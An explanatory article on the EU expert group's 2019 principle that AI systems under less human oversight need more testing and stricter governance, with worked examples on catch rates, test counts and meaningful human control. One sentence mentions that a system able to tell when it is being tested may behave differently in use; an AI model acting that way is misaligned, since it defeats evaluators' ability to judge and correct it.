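# The principle that AI systems under less human control need more testing and stricter rules

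## The principle and the words it uses

An expert group advising the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, stated the principle in April 2019 in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. All other things being equal, the group wrote, an AI system needs "more extensive testing" and "stricter governance" when humans can exercise less oversight over it. Human oversight means watching an AI system and being able to correct, override or stop it. A program that drafts letters for a clerk to read and sign would therefore need less testing than the same program sending the letters itself.

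In the preceding sentence, the group says that organisations may need human oversight in varying degrees to support other safety and control measures, depending on where they use the system and what could go wrong. Across the two sentences, the group treats human oversight as one of several safeguards, so the others have to make up for any limits on what a person can do.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission had set up to represent companies, researchers and other interested parties, wrote the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a first draft in December 2018 received more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, one of the group's 52 members called the result a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best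 text on the subject in the world.

The guidelines are not legally binding. The European Commission welcomed them in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day. The paper repeats the sentence on oversight and testing word for word and states that the guidelines create no new legal obligations. It adds that existing EU law, such as the law on product safety and data protection, already covers some of the same matters. "Required" in the original sentence is therefore an ethical demand on those who build, supply and use AI, with no penalty attached.

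The December 2018 draft by the expert group (AI HLEG) tied more testing and stricter governance to the "greater degree of autonomy that is given to an AI system", whereas the final version refers to the oversight a human can exercise. Autonomy is how far a system is designed to act without a person's decision. Oversight also depends on how many people work with the system, and on their time and skill. For example, two hospitals may install the same software to rank patients by urgency. In one, a nurse checks each ranking, and in the other, a nurse has forty screens to watch. The software is equally autonomous in both, so the draft would treat them alike, but the final version would require more testing at the second hospital.

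The word "can" is therefore important, because the control a person has in use (retained control) may be much less than the control they formally have (nominal control). Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like* reports that the UK's data protection regulator warns against human review that is only a "token gesture". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how reviewers lose the skill to spot errors once a system does the work they used to practise on.

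### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The guidelines name three arrangements for oversight.

*Human-in-the-loop* means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system, each time it turns an input into an output. For example, a phone may suggest a reply to a message but send it only when its owner taps the suggestion. The expert group remarked that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". An email provider could not hire enough people to approve every decision of its spam filter, and few customers would want strangers reading their mail. A car's automatic emergency brake has to act before the driver could approve it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, paraphrases the term as intervention at every stage of the AI "lifecycle". That is a different requirement, because people can take part in designing, installing and updating a system without ever seeing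 one of its decisions.

In the 2019 guidelines, *human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. For example, the engineers behind a navigation app change how it chooses routes and watch for reports that it is sending lorries down narrow lanes, but they do not approve each driver's route. Elsewhere the phrase usually means, more narrowly, that a supervisor watches a system live and can step in before harm occurs. The guidelines' definition also covers people who could intervene only before release, so a system may meet it even when nobody can stop a particular bad decision.

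*Human-in-command* means that someone can oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all. A head teacher is in command of an essay-marking program when she allows it for homework, bars it from final exams and lets her staff change any mark it gives.

These three labels describe different kinds of human control rather than higher and lower levels of it. The head teacher has wide authority but may never look at a marked essay, while the phone's owner sees every reply but has no say in how the software works. One system can have people in all three positions at once. The labels also don't indicate how many errors those people would catch.

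### Risk, and rules that follow it

The principle is part of risk-based regulation, in which riskier activities face stricter requirements. The main example is the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission's *Article 3* page on the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The idea is older than AI law. *Risk*, a glossary entry from ERA, the EU's railway agency, gives almost the same definition from the EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety.

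Both the probability and the severity of harm matter in the definition. The Commission's 2019 policy paper compares an AI application that suggests an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and concludes that the book tool could be supervised less stringently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the book tool makes a poor suggestion one time in five and the medical tool misses a tumour one time in a thousand. The book tool fails 200 times as often, but a poor suggestion wastes a reader's evening, while a missed tumour may lead to a patient's death. Many risk analysts would multiply probability by severity to get an expected harm. The legal definition refers only to a combination of the two and gives no formula.

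The European Commission's *Recital 26*, part of the Act's preamble, commits lawmakers to fitting the type and content of rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks. They prohibit some practices, set requirements for "high-risk" systems and require transparency for certain others. Most applications face minimal rules or none. Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, an explanation by the German regulator, gives spam filters, product suggestions, customer service chatbots and computer games as examples.

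Human oversight affects the probability of harm but usually not its severity. A person who notices a wrong output and corrects it in time keeps the failure from causing harm, so removing that person makes harm more likely even though the system itself is no worse. This is why the 2019 principle fits within risk-based regulation, but it covers only one component of risk. A surgical robot controlled by a surgeon, for example, poses much more risk than the spam filter, which runs with almost no oversight.

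Regulators who sort systems into broad classes can miss these differences. Ebers (2024) argues that some of the AI Act's main provisions are not truly risk-based, and criticizes the Act for relying little on empirical evidence, not weighing benefits against risks, and not classifying risks case by case. The last criticism applies directly to oversight, because the two hospitals use the same software and only a case-by-case classification would distinguish them.

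### More evidence and more limits

"More extensive testing" and "stricter governance" are separate demands, and meeting one does not meet the other.

Testing means gathering evidence about how a system behaves, before or during use. In the 2018 draft, the expert group said that traditional testing is not enough for AI because intelligent systems are non-deterministic, meaning the same input may not always produce the same output. The group wanted testing to start early and continue throughout the system's life, especially after deployment, with as diverse a group of testers as possible. Where feasible, it also wanted adversarial tests, in which people try to make the system fail, and bounties for people who find faults.

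The principle is most useful when "governance" means binding limits and duties, such as a permitted scope, a licence, a duty to report failures or an audit. Tests may show that a system misreads handwritten forms, but it takes a rule to stop people using it on them. Without binding rules, an organisation can test thoroughly, learn that its system is unsafe and keep using it. Rules also depend on testing, because a regulator without evidence has to guess where to set the limits.

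The expert group did not always use "governance" so narrowly. In one passage of the draft, it wrote of levels of governance "incl. human oversight". If governance includes oversight, then "stricter governance" for a system with little oversight could just mean more oversight, which would make the principle circular. Keeping the two separate gives the principle a definite meaning, which is that a system needs more testing and stricter limits when people can do less to oversee it.

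### Compensating, restoring or forbidding

Even so, making up for missing oversight is only one possible response to it. For example, a welfare office might use an AI system that reads applications and refuses those it classifies as ineligible. The refusal letters go out overnight, before any caseworker sees them.

The office could *compensate*. Before launch, it runs the system on several thousand old claims that experienced caseworkers have already decided, and checks which kinds of claimant it gets wrong. After launch, caseworkers decide a random sample of the refused claims afresh every week. The authorities let the system refuse claims only on grounds that require little judgement, such as an income above the legal limit. They also require the office to keep records, admit an outside auditor and switch the system off if wrongful refusals pass a set rate. For most claimants, still no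 one reads the file before the letter goes out. The office relies on having good reason to expect few errors and on finding out quickly if there are more.

It could instead restore control, so that the system only recommends a refusal and a caseworker with the file, enough time and the authority to disagree makes the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act takes this approach by requiring effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk obligations, as shown in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The same paper points out that an inspector can check documentation or cybersecurity against a standard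 much more easily than the effectiveness of a human overseer. Even with control restored, someone still has to test the caseworker and the system together.

Or the legislature could *forbid* the use. The office may then not use AI to refuse claims, even as advice, and caseworkers decide as they did before. This removes the system's errors, along with whatever it did better or faster than the staff. Some laws worded as bans in effect restore human control instead. For example, the office can comply with a rule of "no refusal without a human decision" by putting a caseworker back in the process.

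Taken alone, the 2019 sentence describes testing and rules as compensation for less human oversight, and it sets no minimum of oversight below which they stop being enough. The expert group also allowed other responses. Its draft called for "more or earlier human intervention" where a system's impact on society is greater, and human-in-command includes deciding not to use a system at all. The choice depends partly on the caseworker's purpose. If she is there to catch mistakes, good evidence and tight limits might be able to replace her. But In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* traces the AI Act's oversight requirement to the respect for human autonomy in the 2019 guidelines. On that view, a claimant may be owed a decision by a person however accurate the machine is, and then no amount of testing would compensate for the caseworker's absence.

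### What "all other things being equal" holds fixed

The opening words of the sentence limit it to cases that differ only in how much control humans have. For example, two welfare offices might use the same software on the same number of claims from the same sort of claimants. The software errs equally often in both, a wrongful refusal does equal damage, and an appeal takes equally long. In one office a caseworker reads each refusal before it goes out, and in the other nobody does. The principle implies that the second office needs more testing and stricter rules than the first, but not how much more.

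If two systems also differ in other ways, the one under less human control does not necessarily need more testing. If the second office handles only applications for free library cards, it may need less testing than the first, whether or not it has a reader. Pinsent Masons drops the qualification when it advises businesses that less oversight calls for more testing and governance. Taken literally, that advice would require more testing for a spam filter than for a surgical robot under closer human control.

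In practice other things are seldom equal, because organisations have reasons for removing people. Sometimes there are more cases than the staff can handle, which leaves more room for harm and strengthens the argument for testing, and sometimes the system has improved, which weakens it. An accurate system with no reviewer may do more or less harm than a mediocre one with a reviewer, depending on how many of the mediocre system's failures the reviewer would catch.

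## What it means for a person to keep control

How much control a person keeps depends on how likely they are to notice a harmful failure and correct it in time. The catch rate (c) measures this as the share of harmful failures that the overseer detects and corrects before they do damage. If a pharmacy's dispensing machine would send out 100 wrong doses a year and the pharmacist stops 60 of them, her catch rate is 0.6.

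Retained control is easy to confuse with autonomy, formal authority, oversight or responsibility. If the pharmacy doubles the pharmacist's workload, she will probably catch a smaller share of the machine's errors, even though the machine's autonomy and her formal authority stay the same. The pharmacy's rules may still let her block any parcel, but that control is only nominal on days when she is too busy to look at one. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI risks in critical infrastructure, warns that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during incidents.

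A person can oversee a system diligently and still miss its errors. A pharmacist may check the label on every box from a dispensing machine against the contents, but if the machine fills a box and prints its label from the same faulty record, the two will match and she will miss the error.

Responsibility means having to answer for the result. An employer can blame the pharmacist for wrong doses that she had no chance of spotting. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

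### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight more sharply than the EU's expert group did. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, they define control as operational action taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures. They define oversight as either policy and governance or review after the fact. They call control and oversight together "supervision".

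A welfare caseworker who reads each refusal before it goes out exercises control in this sense, while one who rechecks a sample of last week's refusals exercises oversight. The expert group uses "human oversight" for both, and also for the decision whether to use the system at all.

Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming (adversarial testing before release) as a form of oversight, while the expert group lists it under testing. Under Manheim and Homewood's definition, the 2019 principle would be partly circular, because some testing would itself count as oversight. The same problem would arise if "governance" included oversight.

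Manheim and Homewood's "control" also includes limits that work without anyone watching. Their example is a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for human oversight, so engineers build the limits in beforehand. The engine is under control in their sense, but the driver's catch rate for a mistimed injection is zero. Built-in limits lower the failure rate, the share of cases in which the system would do something harmful if left alone, but they don't help the driver catch the failures that remain.

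Whether a person's work counts as oversight or control depends partly on how the system is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector at the end of an automated production line. Her work is oversight if managers treat her as an outside check on the line, and control if they treat her and the line as one larger system, though she rejects the same number of faulty parts either way. In both cases she must be able to detect failures, which Manheim and Homewood consider indispensable to all oversight. They also point out that oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to control. For example, an alarm is useful only if someone who hears it can act.

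### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. She must have some way to avert the harm (causal power), know when and how to use it (epistemic access), be in a state to follow through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

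A person watching a factory robot, whose arm may swing into a worker, can fail any one of these while meeting the other three.

- *Causal power.* She sees the arm swing and hits the stop button at once, but the button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", because she only seems able to influence the robot.
- *Epistemic access.* The button works, but her screen shows where the arm is supposed to be rather than where it is, so everything looks normal.
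- *Self-control.* The screen is accurate, but she is at the end of a double shift and has fallen asleep.
- *Fitting intentions.* She is awake and sees the danger, but her bonus depends on output, so she lets the robot run and hopes the worker moves.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes several failures of human oversight. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of domestic violence. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, could in theory override the system, but many passed notices without proper review because management rewarded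 volume. Polish job advisers had too much work and too little training, and managers in some offices discouraged or prohibited overrides.

It isn't always clear which condition has failed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Sterz and colleagues treat it as a loss of self-control when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A driver who chooses to watch a show might instead lack fitting intentions. The difference matters because shorter shifts may help a driver who can't concentrate but not one who doesn't care.

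Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. They also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. Someone can therefore be fully responsible but ineffective as a safeguard, like the robot operator who thinks of her bonus.

### Acting before the harm is done

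Sterz and colleagues treat time mainly as something that can undermine the other conditions. If an operator can override an output only for a split second, she may have no causal power in practice. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make time part of the definition, so people have control only if they can act "while intervention can still alter the outcome". They conclude that someone must be able to prevent or constrain an irreversible decision beforehand.

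To keep control, a person must be able to correct a system's mistake before it causes harm, which may be well after the system has acted. Manheim and Homewood give the example of bank fraud. A bank may miss a fraudulent payment when it goes through but find it soon enough to reverse it. That correction still comes in time if the customer didn't need the money in the meantime.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps), distinguishes between setting limits before an agent acts, stopping it while it is acting, and reversing the action afterwards. In the incidents studied, users had ways to hand over authority but almost none to limit it. Those who regained control generally did so through outside means, such as an administrator or a second device.

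Whether a person can undo an action also depends on choices that designers make in advance. An email program that keeps deleted messages for 30 days gives its owner a month to notice a mistake. If the program erases messages immediately, adding an "undo" button later won't bring them back.

### Tracking and tracing

Another way to judge control is by whether a system acts on human reasons, rather than by whether someone can step in. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. It still has no universally accepted definition.

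In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed a philosophical account of meaningful human control. They argue that being present is not enough, since a person who only pushes a button when a light goes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

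*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander wants to spare children, the weapon has to recognise children and hold its fire when they are there, and it has to do so reliably across different circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers only because it was tracking the snow in the background of most of the wolf photos, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

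*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink. Tracing can fail even when many people are involved, if no single person understands both things. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

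Neither condition requires a person who can intervene at the last moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a driverless vehicle that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with the causal, operational link that engineers usually mean by control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies tracking to AI agents and treats oversight as mainly specifying the task and inspecting the agent's work, not watching it live.

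A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even though nobody has retained control over it. A passenger lift plausibly meets both conditions for meaningful human control. It goes where people ask, its doors reopen if someone is in the way, and an engineer who understands it answers for its safety. But if the brake fails, no passenger can correct the fault in time, so the catch rate is close to zero. People accept lifts because engineers test them thoroughly and regulations mandate inspections, which is the kind of compensation for limited control that the 2019 principle requires.

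Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good results either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Both of their conditions hold, because the weapon serves her reasons and the attack traces back to her. Their account helps settle whose act it was. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a still broader notion of being in control, the ability to "set and get goals". A lift passenger who reaches her floor is in control in that sense, although she can do nothing about the brake. The catch rate is more useful for deciding how much testing a system needs, because it measures how many failures a person would stop.

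### The steps that make up a catch

To catch a failure, the overseer has to notice a possible problem, judge correctly that it is real, and be willing and able to act in time. Epistemic access helps her notice and judge, self-control keeps her attentive, fitting intentions make her willing to act, and causal power gives her the means and the time.

The catch rate is the product of her success at each step. The table follows 1,000 wrong doses past the pharmacist, with invented numbers.

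| Step | Success rate at this step | Wrong doses she can still catch |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the parcel looks unusual | 80% | 800 |
| Judges correctly that the dose is wrong | 75% | 600 |
| Is willing to hold the parcel | 90% | 540 |
| Has the means to hold it | 80% | 432 |
| Acts before the patient takes the dose | 75% | 324 |

Her catch rate is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.324, so she stops fewer than a third of the wrong doses even though she succeeds at least three times in four at every step.

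The catch rate cannot be higher than the success rate at the weakest step. If a better screen let the pharmacist notice every unusual parcel, her catch rate would rise only to 0.405. If the courier always collected the parcels before she could hold them, her catch rate would be zero, no matter how well the pharmacy had trained her.

Each percentage applies only to the failures she handled successfully at the previous step. She correctly judges 75% of the 800 failures she has noticed, not of all 1,000. Multiplying averages measured separately for each step may therefore give the wrong answer. The failures that are easiest to notice may also be the easiest to judge, and a rush of customers may make her both less observant and slower.

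The catch rate also leaves out the harm an overseer can do. A pharmacist who blocked every parcel would stop all the wrong doses, but patients with correct prescriptions would go without their medicine. Blocking a correct prescription is a false override, in which the overseer changes a correct output into a wrong one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists both detection and false intervention as things to measure.

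### Hard cases

A housing clerk receives a list of 400 applicants ranked by a computer program. She signs it, and the top 20 get flats. Formally she makes the decision, but she sees only names and scores. If the program misread one family's income and ranked them 310th, she would almost never catch the error, because nothing on the list would reveal it. Giving her the files of the top 20 would help her spot someone who shouldn't be there, but she still wouldn't find the family at 310. How much control she keeps therefore depends on the type of error as well as on her diligence. The EDPS holds that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat the system as if it were operating autonomously.

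A stop button protects against a run of failures but not against a single irreversible one. Suppose a clinic's software starts emailing test results to the wrong patients, and an employee presses "stop" as soon as she sees the first message go out. If another 500 are waiting, she has stopped those, but she can't retrieve the first. The clinic could fix this by holding each message for ten minutes before sending it.

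Stopping a system may also cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A hospital whose staff no longer know how to admit patients by hand will hesitate to switch off its admissions software, even if the switch works.

When one person supervises fifty machines, her time often limits how many problems she can solve. If each of fifty delivery robots needs help once an hour, and each problem takes two minutes to solve, she has 100 minutes of work every hour. She can deal with at most 30 of the 50 problems. If every problem causes harm unless she solves it within the hour, her catch rate can't exceed 0.6, even if she never makes a mistake. She has more time if a robot can wait safely for help, which it can't do if it has stopped on a railway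 crossing.

Overload can also affect motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Human control is hardest to judge from outside when an expert could intervene but never does. Imagine a radiologist who reviews every scan that a program marks as clear and has not changed one result in five years. She has the skill, time and authority to do so. Perhaps the program has made no mistakes and she would catch one if it did, or perhaps she has stopped looking closely. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, is especially likely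 with reliable systems, because people can then rationally turn their attention elsewhere.

If the purpose of oversight is to prevent harm, the radiologist's ability to intervene shouldn't reduce the amount of testing the program needs when she would never use that ability. One could object that she still can intervene, and that the 2019 principle refers to the oversight a human "can exercise", but a missed tumour harms the patient equally whether she was unable to spot it or didn't look.

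A test can show which explanation is right, but her record can't. *R-BED* credits human oversight only when someone has measured it with seeded errors (mistakes inserted on purpose) at a realistic workload. It gives no credit if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The hospital could mix 60 scans with known tumours, wrongly marked as clear, into the radiologist's normal work. If she caught all 60, her true miss rate could still be as high as 6%, using *R-BED*'s 95% bound for 60 trials without a violation. If she caught none, the hospital would have to treat the program as one that works without a reviewer.

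## How testing and rules can make up for lost control

A simple formula shows what has to change when an overseer catches fewer failures. It is an illustration, not something the EU's expert group proposed:

expected harm = number of cases × f × (1 − c) × severity

Here f is the failure rate, c is the catch rate, and 1 − c is the share of failures the overseer misses. Severity is the average damage from each missed failure. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to decide 200,000 claims a year. The system wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, a caseworker catches 80% of the wrongful refusals, and each missed refusal costs a family £500. The expected harm is 200,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 × £500, or £20,000 a year.

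If the office removes the caseworker, 1 − c rises from 0.2 to 1 and the expected harm rises to £100,000. To get back to £20,000, the office has to cut the product of the other factors to a fifth by letting the system decide fewer claims, using a system that fails less often, or limiting the damage from each failure. Testing shows whether the failure rate, f, is low enough and finds faults for engineers to fix. Rules can change any part of the formula.

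Someone also has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and the law may not specify an amount. Teichmann (2026) notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act requires companies to reduce the remaining risk of high-risk systems to an acceptable level, but sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion on privacy.

### How many tests an overseer can replace

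Testers who see no failures can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. According to the rule of three, if n tests produce no failures, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a certain complication can conclude only that its risk is probably below 1 in 100.

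The 3 comes from the following calculation. If a system fails with probability f in each case, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small f the denominator is close to −f, so n is about 3/f. A system whose failure rate was at the limit would pass all n tests only one time in 20.

Suppose the authorities tolerate one harmful outcome in 100,000 cases. If an overseer catches 90% of failures, the system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 cases, and it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it meets that limit. With no overseer, the limit drops to one failure in 100,000 cases, and the number of tests needed rises to about 300,000.

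| Catch rate | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The reduction in testing is justified only if the overseer catches as many failures as assumed. If the overseer in the second row catches only half, the 30,000 tests support a limit of five harmful outcomes in 100,000, which is five times what the authorities tolerate. Errors in estimating the catch rate matter most for very good overseers. If the rate is 0.98 instead of 0.99, twice as many failures get through, whereas a drop from 0.5 to 0.49 lets through only 2% more.

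Testing the overseer takes far fewer tests than testing the system. If a caseworker catches all of about 30 wrongful refusals that her office has planted in her normal work, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on her miss rate. Those 30 planted errors could justify skipping 270,000 tests of the system, as long as they resemble the errors the system makes. If she misses one, the office needs about 46 planted errors in total to support the same claim. Multiplying the upper limit for the system by the one for the caseworker gives a cautious answer, because the two true rates are unlikely to both be at their limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimistic estimates compound in this way whenever analysts combine probabilities.

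A system that fails once in 10,000 cases is good enough for use with the 90% overseer, but has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails a tenth as often passes about 74% of the time. Developers therefore have to build a system much better than the target to prove that they have met it.

A system can still pass after a failure during testing, but it needs more tests. With one failure, the testers need about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000 to support the same limit. If engineers then change the software to remove the fault, they can't just add new tests to the earlier count. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards without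 a failure.

The tests also have to be independent of each other. An office that tests its system on 30,000 near-identical claims from single tenants learns very little about how the system handles claims from anyone else.

### Rules that reduce the need for tests

Suppose an online shop lets an AI system approve refunds of up to £1,000 with nobody checking them. If each wrongful refund costs the full £1,000, lowering the limit to £100 cuts the loss from each one to a tenth, so the system can fail ten times as often for the same expected loss. If the shop previously tolerated one wrongful refund in 100,000 cases, it can now tolerate one in 10,000 and needs 30,000 tests without a failure instead of 300,000. An overseer who caught 90% of wrongful refunds would reduce the number of tests by the same amount.

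In practice a cap may achieve less. If most wrongful refunds were for £20, the cap hardly changes the average loss. If the system can pay the same customer £100 ten times, the cap doesn't limit the total, so the shop also needs a limit per customer or per day. Some harms, such as a wrongful arrest, can't be made smaller at all.

The limit has to hold even when the AI system fails, so the shop should enforce it in the payment software, which would reject any refund above £100 even if the AI system had approved it. Engineers can check that software far more easily than they can check the AI system. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of separation, with safety-critical functions in simple subsystems that are as independent as possible from the rest of the system.

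Rules on scope lower the failure rate by keeping a system away from the cases it handles badly. Say a welfare office tests its system on 100,000 old application forms and finds 20 failures, 15 of them among the 3,000 handwritten forms. If a rule bars the system from processing handwritten forms, the observed failure rate falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 19,000. Staff have to process those forms themselves, but they spend their time on the cases where the system fails most often.

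A rule can also require a human decision only where a failure would do the most damage. *AI human oversight*, a blog post about a 2025 paper by Zhu, Lu and colleagues, gives the example of a system that must hand any transaction above $1 million to a person, even when it is 99% confident. The post contrasts this with a factory robot whose designers can verify in advance that its arm stays inside its work area. Nobody then needs to supervise the robot's basic movements, because they have been tested and have a built-in limit.

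Limiting the number of cases reduces the total harm while evidence accumulates, though it doesn't make any single case safer. A regulator could approve a system after 30,000 clean tests on the condition that an overseer who catches 90% of failures checks every output. The operator would record every failure, including the ones she caught. After 300,000 cases without a failure, the regulator could let the operator remove her. This only works if someone else rechecks the cases, since otherwise the failures she missed would count as successes.

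### When an overseer makes the result worse

The formula leaves out false overrides. Let g be the share of correct outputs that an overseer wrongly changes, and suppose that her mistakes do as much damage as the system's. Without her, the share of cases that end in harm is f. With her, it is

f × (1 − c) + (1 − f) × g

She makes the result worse when the harm she causes, (1 − f) × g, exceeds the harm she prevents, f × c. If the system rarely fails, this happens when g exceeds about f × c.

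As an AI system improves, its human overseer has to become more accurate to do more good than harm. Consider an overseer who catches 90% of the system's failures but sometimes spoils correct outputs. If the system fails once in 100 cases, she does more good than harm as long as she spoils fewer than about 9 in 1,000 correct outputs. If it fails once in 10,000 cases, that limit falls to about 9 in 100,000. If she then spoils 1 in 1,000, which would be a low error rate in most offices, she prevents nine harmful outcomes in 100,000 cases and causes about 100.

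False overrides often do less damage than the failures they are meant to prevent. If a pharmacist holds back a correct prescription for an hour, the patient may be annoyed, but a wrong dose could kill him. If a false override does a hundredth of the damage of a failure, the pharmacist can make up to a hundred for each failure she prevents before she does more harm than good. Organisations can limit the damage from false overrides by letting overseers delay an output or ask for a second opinion, but not replace the output on their own.

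If an overseer does more harm than good, the operator should remove her or change what she is allowed to do. The 2019 principle allows this but requires more testing once she has gone. The operator needs those tests anyway, to know whether the system fails rarely enough that she does more harm than good.

### Failures that nobody thought to test

The calculations so far assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive. The same program may be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and when they wrote, nobody knew how to convert test results from one environment to another. According to Quartz (2026), analysts make a similar point about the good safety record of Waymo's robotaxis, since the cars drive only on city roads that the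 company has already mapped. A system that can tell when it is being tested poses a related problem, because it may behave differently in use.

Even extensive testing can miss rare cases that cause too many failures. If one real case in 1,000 is of a kind that no tester thought of, and the system fails in a tenth of those, they add ten failures per 100,000 cases, ten times the rate tolerated in the worked example. The system could have passed 300,000 tests without a failure, and another million of the same sort would not reveal the problem.

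People can sometimes catch such failures. After a flood, for example, families from one street may move into a hotel, and the system may refuse them all because it treats a shared address as a sign of fraud. A caseworker may notice that something is wrong even if nobody predicted the flood. Unless the office had limited the system to ordinary addresses, no test or rule written before the flood would have protected these families. This is the main reason 270,000 extra tests may be a poor substitute for a person, even when they come out equal in the calculation.

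This advantage is also hard to measure. An office can plant errors in a caseworker's files and count how many she catches, but this only tests her on the types of error the office has thought of.

### Shared blind spots

An overseer is less useful if she fails in the same cases as the system. Engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version would still work when another failed. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 cases, and failed independently, they would fail together only once in a million. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, several versions were more reliable than one, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently.

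The two reasons they give are that different teams make similar mistakes and that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that a second version helps but no agreement on how much.

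The reasoning about difficult inputs in these studies of paired programs applies equally to a program and a person. Suppose a hospital's software reads 90,000 sharp scans and 10,000 blurred ones. A radiologist catches 98% of errors on sharp scans and 50% on blurred ones. To measure her overall catch rate, the hospital plants errors at random across all the scans and finds that she catches about 93% of them. But the software makes ten errors, nine of them on blurred scans. On average, she will catch about 55% of these, so between four and five will get past her, whereas the hospital expected fewer than one.

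The catch rate in the formula must be the share of the system's own failures that the overseer catches, which may be far below her general accuracy. Planted errors should therefore imitate the system's known failures, including those that are hard to catch.

Blind spots can also come from shared information, as with the pharmacist whose boxes and labels came from the same faulty record. She might spot the error if she saw the doctor's original prescription. The dependence between the system's errors and the overseer's may even help, because overseers are most valuable when they can easily judge the cases that are hard for the system. If a program misreads a decimal point and recommends 50 tablets a day, for example, almost any pharmacist would object.

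### Failure rates too low to test

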